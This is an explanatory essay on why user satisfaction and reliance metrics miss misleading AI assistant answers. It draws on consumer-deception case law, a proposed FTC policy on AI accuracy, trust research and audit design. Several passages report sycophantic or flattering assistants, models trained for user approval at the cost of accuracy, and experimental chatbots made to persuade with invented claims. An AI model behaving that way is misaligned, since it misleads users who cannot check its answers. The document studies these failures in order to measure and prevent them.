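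The judges called the evidence of customer satisfaction "the most obviously flawed". Hair loss speeds up and slows down on its own, and the placebo effect is strong, so customers couldn't tell whether the product worked. The survey was also badly done, because Pantron's sales staff conducted it on calls where they offered customers more of the product, and nobody kept a record of the questions.

The judges didn't discuss the rise from 29.4% to 70%, which could have occurred because dissatisfied buyers quit, not because the product worked better with time. Suppose 300 of 1,000 buyers think the product is working, and all of them continue for six months. If 130 of the other 700 also continue, about 70% of the remaining users are satisfied, even if the product has grown no hair and no buyer has changed their mind.

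The figure for repeat orders can also overstate how many customers came back, because it counts orders rather than people. If 800 customers buy once and 200 buy five times, repeat buyers account for 1,000 of the 1,800 orders, or 56%, though four in five customers never came back. The court saw repeat orders as part of the harm. It said that if companies could rely on the placebo effect, they could "fleece large numbers of consumers" who kept buying a useless product because they couldn't evaluate it.

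An expert witness, Dr. Andreasen, gave several reasons why dissatisfied customers might not ask for a refund. They might think it wasn't worth the trouble, feel guilty for having been deceived, or blame themselves for not following the instructions. These reasons resemble the trouble of switching and the self-blame that can keep people using an assistant. They also make a refund rate almost impossible to interpret. A 3% rate could mean that 3% of customers were dissatisfied, if all of them asked for a refund, or that 60% were, if only one in twenty of them asked.

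The court gave no separate reason for disregarding the lack of complaints, but the same reasoning applies. Customers who can't tell that a product is useless see no reason to complain, and others may not bother.

Pantron's guarantee didn't protect it from having to give up its profits either. The court reasoned that many unhappy customers never claim refunds, so a dishonest company could offer them and still keep most of the money. (In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision used in such cases doesn't allow courts to order these payments. It didn't change the test for deception.)

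### Why satisfied customers are no defence

A second appeals court considered testimonials in *Federal Trade Commission v. QT, Inc.* (Easterbrook, 2008). QT sold the Q-Ray Ionized Bracelet as a cure for chronic pain. Judge Easterbrook wrote that testimonials "are not a form of proof", because someone whose pain fades after putting on a bracelet might have felt better without it.

The one study in the company's favour compared "active" bracelets with "inactive" ones and found that both reduced reported pain by the same modest amount. QT argued that this vindicated its claims, since a placebo works only if the patient believes in it. On that view, the lies themselves relieved the pain. Easterbrook replied that the law has no exception for "beneficial deceit", and that people in pain might pay $200 for a bracelet when a one-cent aspirin would have done more for them.

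Two of QT's false claims would also have improved its metrics. It told customers that the effect wore off after a year or two, which gave them a reason to buy another bracelet. It also said that each bracelet worked only for its first wearer, which made it harder for customers to notice that the product was useless when friends tried it on and felt nothing.

Easterbrook was less strict than the judges in Pantron's case. He thought a vague promise of less pain without the side effects of drugs might be true because of the placebo effect. Likewise, an assistant that comforts someone who asked for comfort has delivered what it promised. But it misleads the user if the comfort depends on a false claim about something else, such as whether a business is sound.

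In 1989, the same court had stated the general rule that having some satisfied customers is not a defence. The case, *FTC v. Amy Travel Service*, concerned a company that sold holiday vouchers by telephone.

The rule is about liability and doesn't imply that satisfaction is never evidence. A company that misled 5% of its customers about something important may have broken the law even if the other 95% were delighted. A survey that accurately recorded their delight wouldn't help the company in court.

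Satisfied customers are no defence, but their satisfaction can be evidence about how many people were misled, depending on what customers can check. Suppose the FTC accuses an online pharmacy of taking money for pills and never sending them. Thousands of repeat orders would be strong evidence that the pills arrived, because customers know whether they got a parcel, but weak evidence that the pills worked. In Pantron's case, the judges weighed the company's figures by considering what customers could know about their own hair, and concluded that the figures proved very little.

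These cases show that ratings are poor evidence about credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. They provide little evidence about ratings of answers that users can check, so they do not show that an assistant's ratings are worthless.

### What the law accepts instead

A court starts with the net impression a company conveyed to its customers, meaning what a reasonable person would take from the whole message. Accurate small print therefore doesn't necessarily make up for a misleading headline. QT's television advertisements promised refunds for 30 days and suggested ordering online, but its websites allowed returns for only ten days. The court found that QT had deceived its customers, even though the websites disclosed the shorter period on a page several clicks away.

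Judges can often determine the net impression by reading the advertisement. When the message is less clear, the FTC and companies use copy tests, which are surveys of what people understood a message to mean. A good copy test includes a control group, because people guess and bring their own beliefs to what they read.

Suppose 200 people see an assistant's advertisement that includes a picture of a doctor, and 45% of them say it means that a doctor has checked the medical answers. Another 200 see the same advertisement without the picture, and 20% of them say this. The picture accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points. If no doctor checks the answers, the picture has misled about a quarter of the people who saw it. A satisfaction survey of the same 400 people could easily miss this, because it would measure how they felt rather than what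 they believed.

Evidence of this kind also has limits, as the FTC found in a case against the satellite television company DirecTV. The FTC argued that the company's advertisements hid that a low introductory price lasted only for the first year of a two-year contract. In 2018, after the FTC had presented its evidence at trial, a federal judge in California ruled for DirecTV on most of the case. The FTC had challenged more than 40,000 advertisements, which presented the terms in different ways. Its evidence about consumers included a copy test of a single print advertisement, and the judge would not assume that the result held for the rest.

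This would be a much bigger problem with an AI assistant because it writes a new answer for each user, while each DirecTV advertisement was the same for every viewer. A copy test could show that one answer about one lease misleads tenants, but it would prove little about billions of other answers. To judge the assistant as a whole, the FTC would need a representative sample of its answers. Alternatively, it could look for a message that every user gets, such as the company's claims about accuracy.

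Once a court knows what a company claimed, it has to decide whether the claim was justified. The FTC can argue that the claim was false, which it has to prove, or that the company had no reasonable basis for it, which depends on what evidence the company held. The judges in Pantron's case were puzzled that the FTC had dropped the second argument, which they thought would almost certainly have succeeded.

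How much evidence a company needs for a claim depends partly on whether consumers can judge the claim for themselves. The harder that is, the better the evidence has to be. Otherwise, a company that sold a useless remedy could rely on customers who couldn't tell that it didn't work. Easterbrook added that the cost of testing should be proportionate. The seller of a bandage treated with iodine doesn't need a clinical trial before saying it reduces the risk of infection, and it makes no sense to spend $1 million testing a claim worth $10,000.

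The evidence also has to match the claim. A sound survey would be enough to support an advertised claim that 95% of users are satisfied with an assistant, but a company that advertises its assistant as accurate needs to have tested the answers. The FTC applied this standard in its 2025 case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found the tool to be 53% accurate on general text.

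### The FTC's proposal on AI and accuracy

All of these cases are about what companies said to sell something. It is less clear how the law applies to what an assistant says once people are using it. On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to ask for comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026), which argues that the marketing of AI systems amounts to a promise about their answers.

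Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's summary, explains the FTC's reasoning that consumers expect AI systems to aim for accuracy because companies present them as tools that give the best answer they reasonably can. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal without telling users has therefore probably deceived them. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC's examples of marketing that creates this expectation include Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".

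The FTC treats users' trust as a reason for concern. It notes that people have learned to trust AI systems on health, money and relationships, and cites a finding that they accept most answers without checking them. The FTC reasons that a hidden change to the answers could therefore do more damage, because few people would catch it. A company might report the same facts to investors as proof of a good product.

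The proposal doesn't cover hallucinations that result from the limits of the technology. But Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) points out that a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen. For example, an unintended error about whether two medicines are safe together would be exempt, but falsely advertising that such errors almost never happen would not be.

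It is harder to say whether the proposal would cover an assistant that learned to sound confident or to flatter because users rewarded it. Its examples are ideological, such as training a model to correct what its developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts, but its reasoning is more general. Spencer Fane lists profit among the motives that make no difference, and winning users' approval is a goal other than accuracy. A company that advertised accuracy while knowingly training for approval in ways that made the assistant less accurate would seem to fit the theory. The company could reply that it never meant to reduce accuracy, or that users expect an assistant to be agreeable. The proposal accepts that users want a balance of qualities, including brevity, clarity and relevance as well as accuracy (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*).

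In practice, the distinction between hallucination and steering would be hard to apply. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* notes that AI systems give different answers to the same question, and that the FTC has no test for telling an honest mistake from a deliberate one. Internal documents might help. If they showed that a company's own tests had found a new version more sycophantic, and that the company released it because users liked it, they would be better evidence than any collection of answers.

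Companies could comply by telling users about the other goal, but the notice would have to be prominent and persistent. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. However, disclosure might do little for users, since the warning labels described earlier barely changed how much a sycophantic chatbot influenced people. A company could therefore satisfy the FTC and still mislead users.

### Objections to the proposal

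The strongest opposition came from civil liberties groups. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment's free speech protections because the government would decide which answers are accurate enough. They say that under the same policy, a newspaper that put some undisclosed goal ahead of accuracy would have to change its editorial practices or print a permanent disclaimer that satisfied a federal agency.

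The groups also dispute that a company "suppresses" accuracy when it adjusts a model. Before post-training, a model reproduces patterns in text, so developers have no neutral source of truth to distort. The groups say individual statements can be accurate or inaccurate, but calling a whole model accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine's algorithm accurate.

That last point seems overstated. A company can measure how often its model is wrong about drug interactions or tax deadlines, even though nobody can give a model a single score for truthfulness on every subject. The groups argue more convincingly that every assistant reflects somebody's choices, so there is no unaltered version to compare it with. They accept that the FTC can act against false marketing claims.

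The International Center for Law & Economics raises an objection similar to the argument from good metrics. It says companies whose chatbots repeatedly fail to satisfy users risk losing them to competitors, since consumers can compare products and switch. Its example is a Google chatbot that the company quickly revised after the public criticized its ideologically charged falsehoods. But those mistakes were obvious, and competition does much less to correct the errors at issue here, which leave users satisfied.

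ICLE also points out that the major companies don't promise perfect accuracy. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells users in its terms to confirm answers independently. These warnings make it harder to argue that a reasonable person expects every answer to be right. But they don't identify which answers are likely to be wrong, or disclose that training might have made the wrong ones more persuasive. In Pantron's case, the trial judge had required the company to disclose that accepted scientific studies didn't support its claim. The appeals court ruled that this disclosure was inadequate because such studies had shown that the product didn't work.

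Other objections concern the politics of the proposal. It says that state laws can conflict with the federal ban on deception, and names a Colorado law that makes AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). ICLE, which likes the idea of national rules, thinks the argument fails too, because it knows of no state law that makes it impossible to obey both. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. (NCLC, the National Consumer Law Center, represents people on low incomes.)

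Sayyed (2026), a critic writing for the think tank TechFreedom, agrees with the FTC that AI products have no exemption from Section 5, and cites the agency's cases against Workado and several other companies. The disagreement is over whether an assistant's answers can break a promise the company made only in general terms.

The comment period closed on 31 July. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets existing law, and courts could disagree.

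### The attorneys general and sycophancy

State officials have addressed sycophancy more directly. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general, who enforce their states' consumer protection laws, wrote to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They warned that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" had harmed users and might break state law.

The attorneys general asked the companies to test models for harmful outputs before release, allow independent audits, and keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue. They also asked the companies to notify users who had been exposed to harmful outputs, much as they would after a data breach. That request makes sense only if users may not realise that an output has given them a false belief, just as people whose passwords have leaked usually don't know until the company tells them.

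The letter has no legal force by itself, and no court has ruled on its claims. Unlike the FTC's proposal, it addresses the effects of the answers and doesn't depend on a hidden ideological goal.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, has a similar test. A practice is misleading if it deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer and is likely to lead to a decision the consumer wouldn't otherwise have made, even if the information is factually correct. Authorities don't have to prove intent, negligence or actual loss. The directive says the average consumer is not a statistical concept, so judges can rely on their own view of how people would typically react, with or without a survey.

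Two differences matter for AI assistants. First, courts and authorities can require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. Second, under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, the decision in question can be to continue using a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as well as to buy something. If a misleading practice keeps people using an assistant, their continued use could be part of the case against the company, as repeat orders were in the case against Pantron.

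Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app that talked a vulnerable user out of seeing a doctor might qualify. Ordinary flattery of a business plan probably wouldn't, unless the founder stood to lose a great deal of money. The threshold is much higher than in the directive, which doesn't require significant harm.

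The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with manipulative design and features that encourage compulsive use. In its 2026 work programme, it scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies do not yet have to comply with the act.

In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the rules that had implemented the European directive, but kept the same basic test. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to find that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Britain's advertising code separately requires companies to hold documentary evidence for any objective claim before they publish it. Under the advertising regulator's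 guidance, testimonials alone are not enough, so an advertiser with thousands of satisfied customers still has to show that the product works.

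## Measuring trust by what users do

American courts discount testimonials because a satisfied customer may have no idea whether the product works. A company could therefore ignore what users say about an assistant and look at what they do with its answers. Someone who copies an answer into a tax return has committed to it more than someone who clicks a thumbs-up, so copying is probably better evidence of what the user believes. But it doesn't show that the answer is true, because people also copy false answers that they find convincing.

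### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, separates trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is an action, such as sending a letter that an assistant drafted. Trustworthiness is a property of the assistant and depends on how often it is right and how candid it is about its limits.

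People can rely on a system they don't trust. A clerk who thinks the office assistant is careless may still paste in its summaries because the boss wants forty a day. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, cites earlier research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Their ideal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. To judge whether trust is calibrated, a company has to measure the assistant's accuracy as well as users' attitudes.

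### Weight of advice

Psychologists often study reliance by having a "judge" make an estimate, hear an adviser's estimate, and then give a final one. The weight of advice is how far the judge moved, as a share of the distance to the adviser's estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

A weight of advice of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. In one experiment that Jones and colleagues describe, people guessed the years of historical events. Suppose someone guesses that the US Constitution was signed in 1800, an assistant says 1780, and they settle on 1785. They have moved 15 of the 20 years toward the advice, so the weight is 0.75. The right answer is 1787, so the advice reduced their error from 13 years to 2. If the assistant had said 1820 and they had given it the same weight, they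 would have settled on 1815 and been 28 years off. The weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases, even though the advice made the second answer worse.

The measure also fails when the assistant agrees with the user. If the assistant repeats the user's own guess of 1800, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, even if the user is now far more confident in the wrong year. This is a serious problem for studies of sycophancy. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* also notes evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

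An average weight can be hard to interpret too. An average of 0.5 could mean that every user moved halfway to the assistant's answer, or that half of them adopted it and the rest ignored it. And few people state a numerical estimate before they ask a question, so researchers who study real conversations have to use cruder measures, such as whether users question an answer or approve an agent's actions.

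### Why total reliance is not enough

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time. Credulous users follow 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Discerning users also follow 90% of its right answers, but only 20% of its wrong ones. A third group can't tell right answers from wrong ones and follows 83% of each.

| Per 1,000 answers | Credulous users | Discerning users | Users who can't tell |
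|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 900 | 810 | 810 | 747 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 100 | 80 | 20 | 83 |
| Overall reliance | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong answers adopted, as a share of all answers | 8% | 2% | 8.3% |

The credulous users adopt four times as many wrong answers as the discerning users, but they follow the assistant only six percentage points more often overall. The users who can't tell adopt about four times as many wrong answers as the discerning users while following the assistant equally often. A company that tracked only how often people followed its assistant couldn't distinguish this last group from the discerning users.

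Appropriate reliance means following an assistant when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. One measure of it is the share of right answers people follow minus the share of wrong answers they follow. The difference is 10 percentage points for the credulous users, 70 for the discerning ones and zero for those who can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

A company should report the two rates separately, because a single score, the share of all answers that people handled correctly, can make blind trust look better than discernment. The credulous users followed 810 right answers and rejected 20 wrong ones, so they score 83%. The discerning users score 89%. Someone who followed every answer without reading it would score 90%, because the assistant is right 90% of the time, and would score even higher with a more accurate assistant.

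To calculate either rate, someone has to establish which answers were wrong. That is feasible for drug doses and tax deadlines but much harder for advice on whether to leave a partner, where there may be no single right answer.

### Experiments in which trust and reliance diverge

Laboratory researchers do know which answers are wrong, because they choose them. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier, students who had seen an assistant give four wrong answers in a row rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7. Yet when it disagreed with them on a fifth question, 61% switched to its answer, compared with 95% of students whose assistant had been right all four times.

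The contrast between 2.5% and 61% is less stark than it looks. The students had been unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. People may also follow advice in a quiz that they wouldn't follow with their own money at stake.

The students' appropriate reliance on that fifth question was no better than that of the users who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. They adopted 82% of the assistant's wrong answers and 76% of its right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better on the first question they discussed, which they had felt sure about. When the assistant disagreed with them on that question, students in this experiment and the next adopted 84% of its right answers and 57% of its wrong ones.

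In that next experiment, another 128 students did the same task, but the researchers never revealed the right answers. On the fifth question, students followed the assistant about 90% of the time whether it had been right every time, half the time or never, even though they rated the always-right assistant as making fewer errors than the other two (3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for each of the others). This is stronger evidence that trust and reliance can diverge, because it compares groups and doesn't require converting a rating into a percentage.

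In a third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was one that each student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who talked with the assistant and learned the right answer after each question, 67% gave up their correct answer if the assistant had been right until then, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Among those who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

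Feedback lets people adjust how much they rely on an assistant, but once students had seen it proved right four times, they were more likely to believe its next false claim. An assistant that is nearly always right may therefore mislead people very effectively when it is wrong. The experiments probably overstate this effect for unintentional errors, because the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up.

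Trust can also be high when advice has no visible effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a donation with either an AI or a human adviser. They judged the AI advisers to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but they gave no more or less than people who had talked to a human or received no advice. The comparison with people who received no advice is more informative. When advisers recommended an amount, AI and human advisers recommended almost the same one, about £36, so their advisees would be expected to give similar amounts.

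Ibrahim and colleagues tested warning labels that lowered trust in a sycophantic chatbot but barely reduced its influence. Trust surveys can therefore overstate an assistant's influence, or record a fall in trust when its influence has barely changed, which is a good reason to measure behaviour directly.

### How often users check

The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy on AI accuracy cites one AI developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without further fact-checking over 90% of the time, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. PPC Land traces the figure to a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. The most likely source is Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which found that users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations and didn't in the other 91.3%.

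Anthropic examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, all of which involved several exchanges. A language model looked for eleven behaviours in each, including whether the user checked "facts and claims that matter". This differs from the FTC's description in several ways:

- The study counted conversations, not outputs. A user who checked one answer out of ten counted as having checked, so the share of individual answers that went unchecked could be higher than 91.3%.
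- It could see only what users typed. Someone who looked up a claim in another browser tab, or already knew it was true, counted as not having checked.
- It didn't test whether Claude's answers were right, or whether every conversation contained a claim worth checking. People who want help with the layout of an app may have no facts to check.

It also didn't establish that users accepted everything they didn't fact-check. They questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of conversations and pointed out that it might be missing context in 20.3%.

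A different definition gives a much higher rate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied two public collections of conversations, mostly with ChatGPT and other well-known assistants. It covered about 369,000 cases in which an assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. This includes replies such as "Are you sure?", in which the user asks the assistant to vouch for itself. It excludes users who left without replying, who may have been satisfied, doubtful or looking for the answer elsewhere.

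A language model also sorted these replies. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "check" labels and 92% of its "challenge" labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges it missed. The collections aren't representative either, since one consists of conversations that people chose to share publicly.

Clicks on cited sources would be a more direct sign of checking, because a user who opens a source can compare it with the answer. But the public collections don't record clicks, and most of the answers in them gave users nothing to click. Biswas and Lin found an explicit web address in only 1.33% of the answers, although 31.9% referred to research, experts or some other authority. (Some of the original links may not have survived when people exported the conversations.)

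A company can count clicks on citations in its own logs, but people may open a page without reading it, and the page may not support the claim. If an assistant quotes the relevant passage in full, users have less reason to click, so better citations could reduce clicks.

Interviews can uncover checks that happen outside the chat. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* reports how 129 people who had signed up for the company's AI courses said they vetted recent work. About half said they checked Claude's output against something external, such as a source document, a test, another person or another AI. The figure is probably lower for ordinary users, because these were mostly daily users who wanted to get better at using AI and were describing their own diligence, but the interviews still show that transcripts can miss many checks.

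The most common barrier to checking was a lack of expertise. Anthropic had expected time pressure to be more common. Some people without technical training said that Claude had led them through software projects in which they couldn't tell good code from bad. They knew the work needed checking but couldn't check it themselves, so a low rate of checking in such projects doesn't mean users trust the answers.

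### Approving actions and delegating important work

Some assistants work as agents that can take actions such as editing files and running code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action unless they change the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

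Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they may not have grown complacent. Anthropic suggests that they had stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections. But interruptions are an imperfect sign of vigilance, since 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

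Approval rates have the same weakness as overall reliance. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a figure that users approve 93% of an agent's permission requests. If 93% of the requests were sound, a perfectly careful user would have that approval rate, but so would someone who rejected 7% of requests at random. The useful figure is how often users approve unsound requests, which can't be determined from the overall approval rate.

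Another possible measure of trust is the importance of the work people hand over. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran for outside researchers, a Stanford group studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026. In over half of them, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. Requests for professional guidance, especially on legal and financial questions, were the most likely to be consequential.

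This doesn't necessarily mean that people trust Claude as they would a lawyer. Someone who asks it about an eviction notice may know that the answer could be wrong but be unable to afford a lawyer. The Stanford group also found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. That is some evidence of care, but a tenant can change the tone of a letter and still leave in a false claim about the notice period. Claude classified the conversations, and Anthropic warns that a poorly worded question could put them in misleading categories.

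### Whether it is reasonable not to check

A company might reply that users have little reason to check an assistant that is usually right. Checking takes time, and people also trust maps, calculators and pharmacists without verifying everything. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four things, namely the chance *e* that the answer is wrong, the chance *q* that a check would catch the error, the harm *h* that the error would do, and the cost *k* of checking. A user saves more than they spend if

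$$e\,q\,h > k$$

Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, and that a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors. Checking saves time on average only if an uncaught error would waste more than about an hour of the user's time. If the assistant improves until 1% of its answers are wrong, that threshold rises to more than ten hours. Sensible users should therefore check less as assistants improve, and a low rate of checking isn't evidence of carelessness.

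Some data from real use support this reply. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public API, the interface other developers use, appeared to be irreversible, and letting an agent make mistakes is less risky when people can easily undo them.

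But there is little sign that users check more when errors are more likely or more harmful, as they would if they were making this trade-off. Anthropic found that users visibly checked facts in 5.5% of conversations that produced something like a document or code, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. On its API, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. There are innocent explanations, since people may test code outside the chat, and nobody can easily approve hundreds of steps one by one, so a higher *k* in the formula could outweigh a higher *e*.

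The calculation also requires users to know roughly how often the assistant is wrong. The students who got no feedback relied equally on an assistant that had always been right and one that had always been wrong, so their own experience of it was not enough. Users can estimate the error rate by occasionally checking answers. If someone checks 20 answers at random and would recognise any error, the chance of finding none is about 82% when 1% of answers are wrong and 12% when 10% are. Finding no errors is almost seven times as likely with the better assistant, which makes it much stronger evidence than a typical satisfaction score. At five minutes each, the 20 checks would take less than two hours.

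This works only for people who can recognise an error, and the first one they find may already have caused harm. Anthropic's interviews included 18 substantial accounts of missing one of Claude's mistakes. Half of the people who gave them said they had changed how they worked as a result, for example by making Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation.

An assistant can mislead users even when they are right not to check its answers. Someone who follows every answer from an assistant that is correct 99% of the time will adopt ten wrong answers in every thousand. Not checking may be sensible, but it is not evidence about what those ten answers led the user to believe.

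## Designing metrics that can detect misleading answers

Users who sensibly check few of the assistant's answers leave little evidence of the errors they come to believe, so someone else has to look for those errors. A metric helps only if its value changes when the assistant is misleading people.

A company can test whether a metric detects misleading answers before relying on it. It can build a version of its assistant that misleads on purpose, give that version and the ordinary one to paid volunteers who learn of the deception afterwards, and check whether the metric differs between the two versions. In a similar experiment by Naveed and Fain, people were about as satisfied with a persona that abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure as they were with the unmodified model.

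### Asking people what they now believe

The copy test from advertising law also works for an assistant's answers. Take the answer that called a flat cheap and left out the clause that doubles the rent after six months. A company could show 600 people a short description of the flat and divide them randomly into three groups of 200. One group gets no answer, one gets the assistant's answer, and one gets the same answer with the clause added. Everyone then says what rent they would expect to pay in the seventh month. The results might look like this:

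| What people read | Share who expect the rent to stay the same |
|---|---|
| No answer | 40% |
| The assistant's answer | 64% |
| The same answer with the clause | 8% |

The false belief was 24 percentage points more common with the assistant's answer than with no answer, with a margin of error of about ten points, and 56 points more common than with the complete answer. The comparison with the complete answer is better for detecting omissions, because it includes people who already held the false belief when they asked and whom the assistant did not correct. The wording of the question used to test for the belief also matters, because "Did you realise that the rent doubles?" would give the clause away.

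One answer is weak evidence about the whole assistant, so it is better to test many answers with a few readers each. If the company tests 300 randomly chosen answers with eight readers each, four of whom see a corrected version, it needs 2,400 readers. At $2 each, they cost $4,800. The experts who write the corrections cost more, since half an hour per answer comes to 150 hours.

The main weakness is that these readers didn't ask the question themselves. Someone about to sign the lease may read more carefully, or may badly want to hear that the flat is cheap. At the end of a chat, a company could ask real users one question about what they believe, after showing a correction to a randomly chosen group of them.

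### Rating an answer twice

A user can also rate an answer, learn what was wrong with it, and rate it again. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with 200 people who shopped with help from one of two chatbots, both versions of a small model. The researchers had trained one chatbot on feedback that simulated shoppers gave immediately, and the other on feedback they gave after seeing how their purchases turned out.

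Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about features and prices. They then bought something or didn't, and rated the chatbot. Buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to return the item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
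| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The first ratings did not show the difference. The benefit score is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable item, and, for a suitable item, the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored below 0 on average, so they would have done better on average to buy nothing.

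A second rating, given after a user learns of an error, shows how much the error matters to them. A misspelt street name would barely change the rating, but a wrong answer about two medicines should change it a lot. This helps a company decide which errors to count, since an answer is misleading only if the false belief matters to the user. The second rating can't discover errors, because someone has to find them before telling the user. Some users should be told that checkers found nothing wrong, in case any reminder of an old answer lowers its rating.

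Asking customers for a second rating after telling them about an assistant's mistakes requires checking its answers, and admitting the mistakes is embarrassing. The result is hard to interpret when ratings hardly fall, because the error may have been trivial or the user may be making excuses for an assistant they chose. In the shopping experiment, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so the second rating would have missed anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase.

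### Going back weeks later

Some errors become apparent only with time. To detect them, a company can ask users weeks later whether they followed the advice and what happened, and compare their outcomes with those of a control group.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 people in the UK for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of them discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later. Of those who had sought advice, 75.6% said they had followed it. A company might report that figure as a success, even though these people's well-being was no better than the control group's. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

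The advice was mostly sound, and the researchers filtered out the few replies that a classifier judged harmful. The experiment therefore shows how to find a missing benefit, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o misled these people.

A company would struggle to match the 95% response rate, which came from participants in a research study. Suppose it asks 1,000 ordinary users whether an answer turned out to be wrong, 200 reply, and 20 of them say yes. The true number of wrong answers could be anywhere from 20 to 820, depending on the 800 who didn't reply. If 950 had replied and 95 had said yes, the range would be 95 to 145.

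The most useful metrics track concrete outcomes, such as whether the tax office accepted a user's return or the code still worked a month later. Where people would often have recovered whatever the assistant said, a company needs to compare users randomly assigned to different versions of the assistant. The main weakness of these metrics is delay. Even a three-week wait is awkward for a company that releases updates every few weeks, and some outcomes take much longer to appear, such as a tenant's rent doubling after six months. Some false beliefs never produce a visible outcome.

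### Auditing random conversations

Experts can look for misleading answers without relying on users at all. The company draws conversations at random, and reviewers check the claims that matter and look for omissions. If they find nothing wrong in 3,000 conversations, the true rate could still be above zero. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate *p* at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

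$$(1 - p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.1\%$$

If an audit finds no misleading conversations, dividing 3 by the number audited gives an approximate 95% upper limit on their true rate. For 3,000 conversations, that limit is 0.1%, but the most serious cases can be rarer. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential distortion in 0.076% of conversations, and at that rate an audit of 3,000 would miss every case about 10% of the time.

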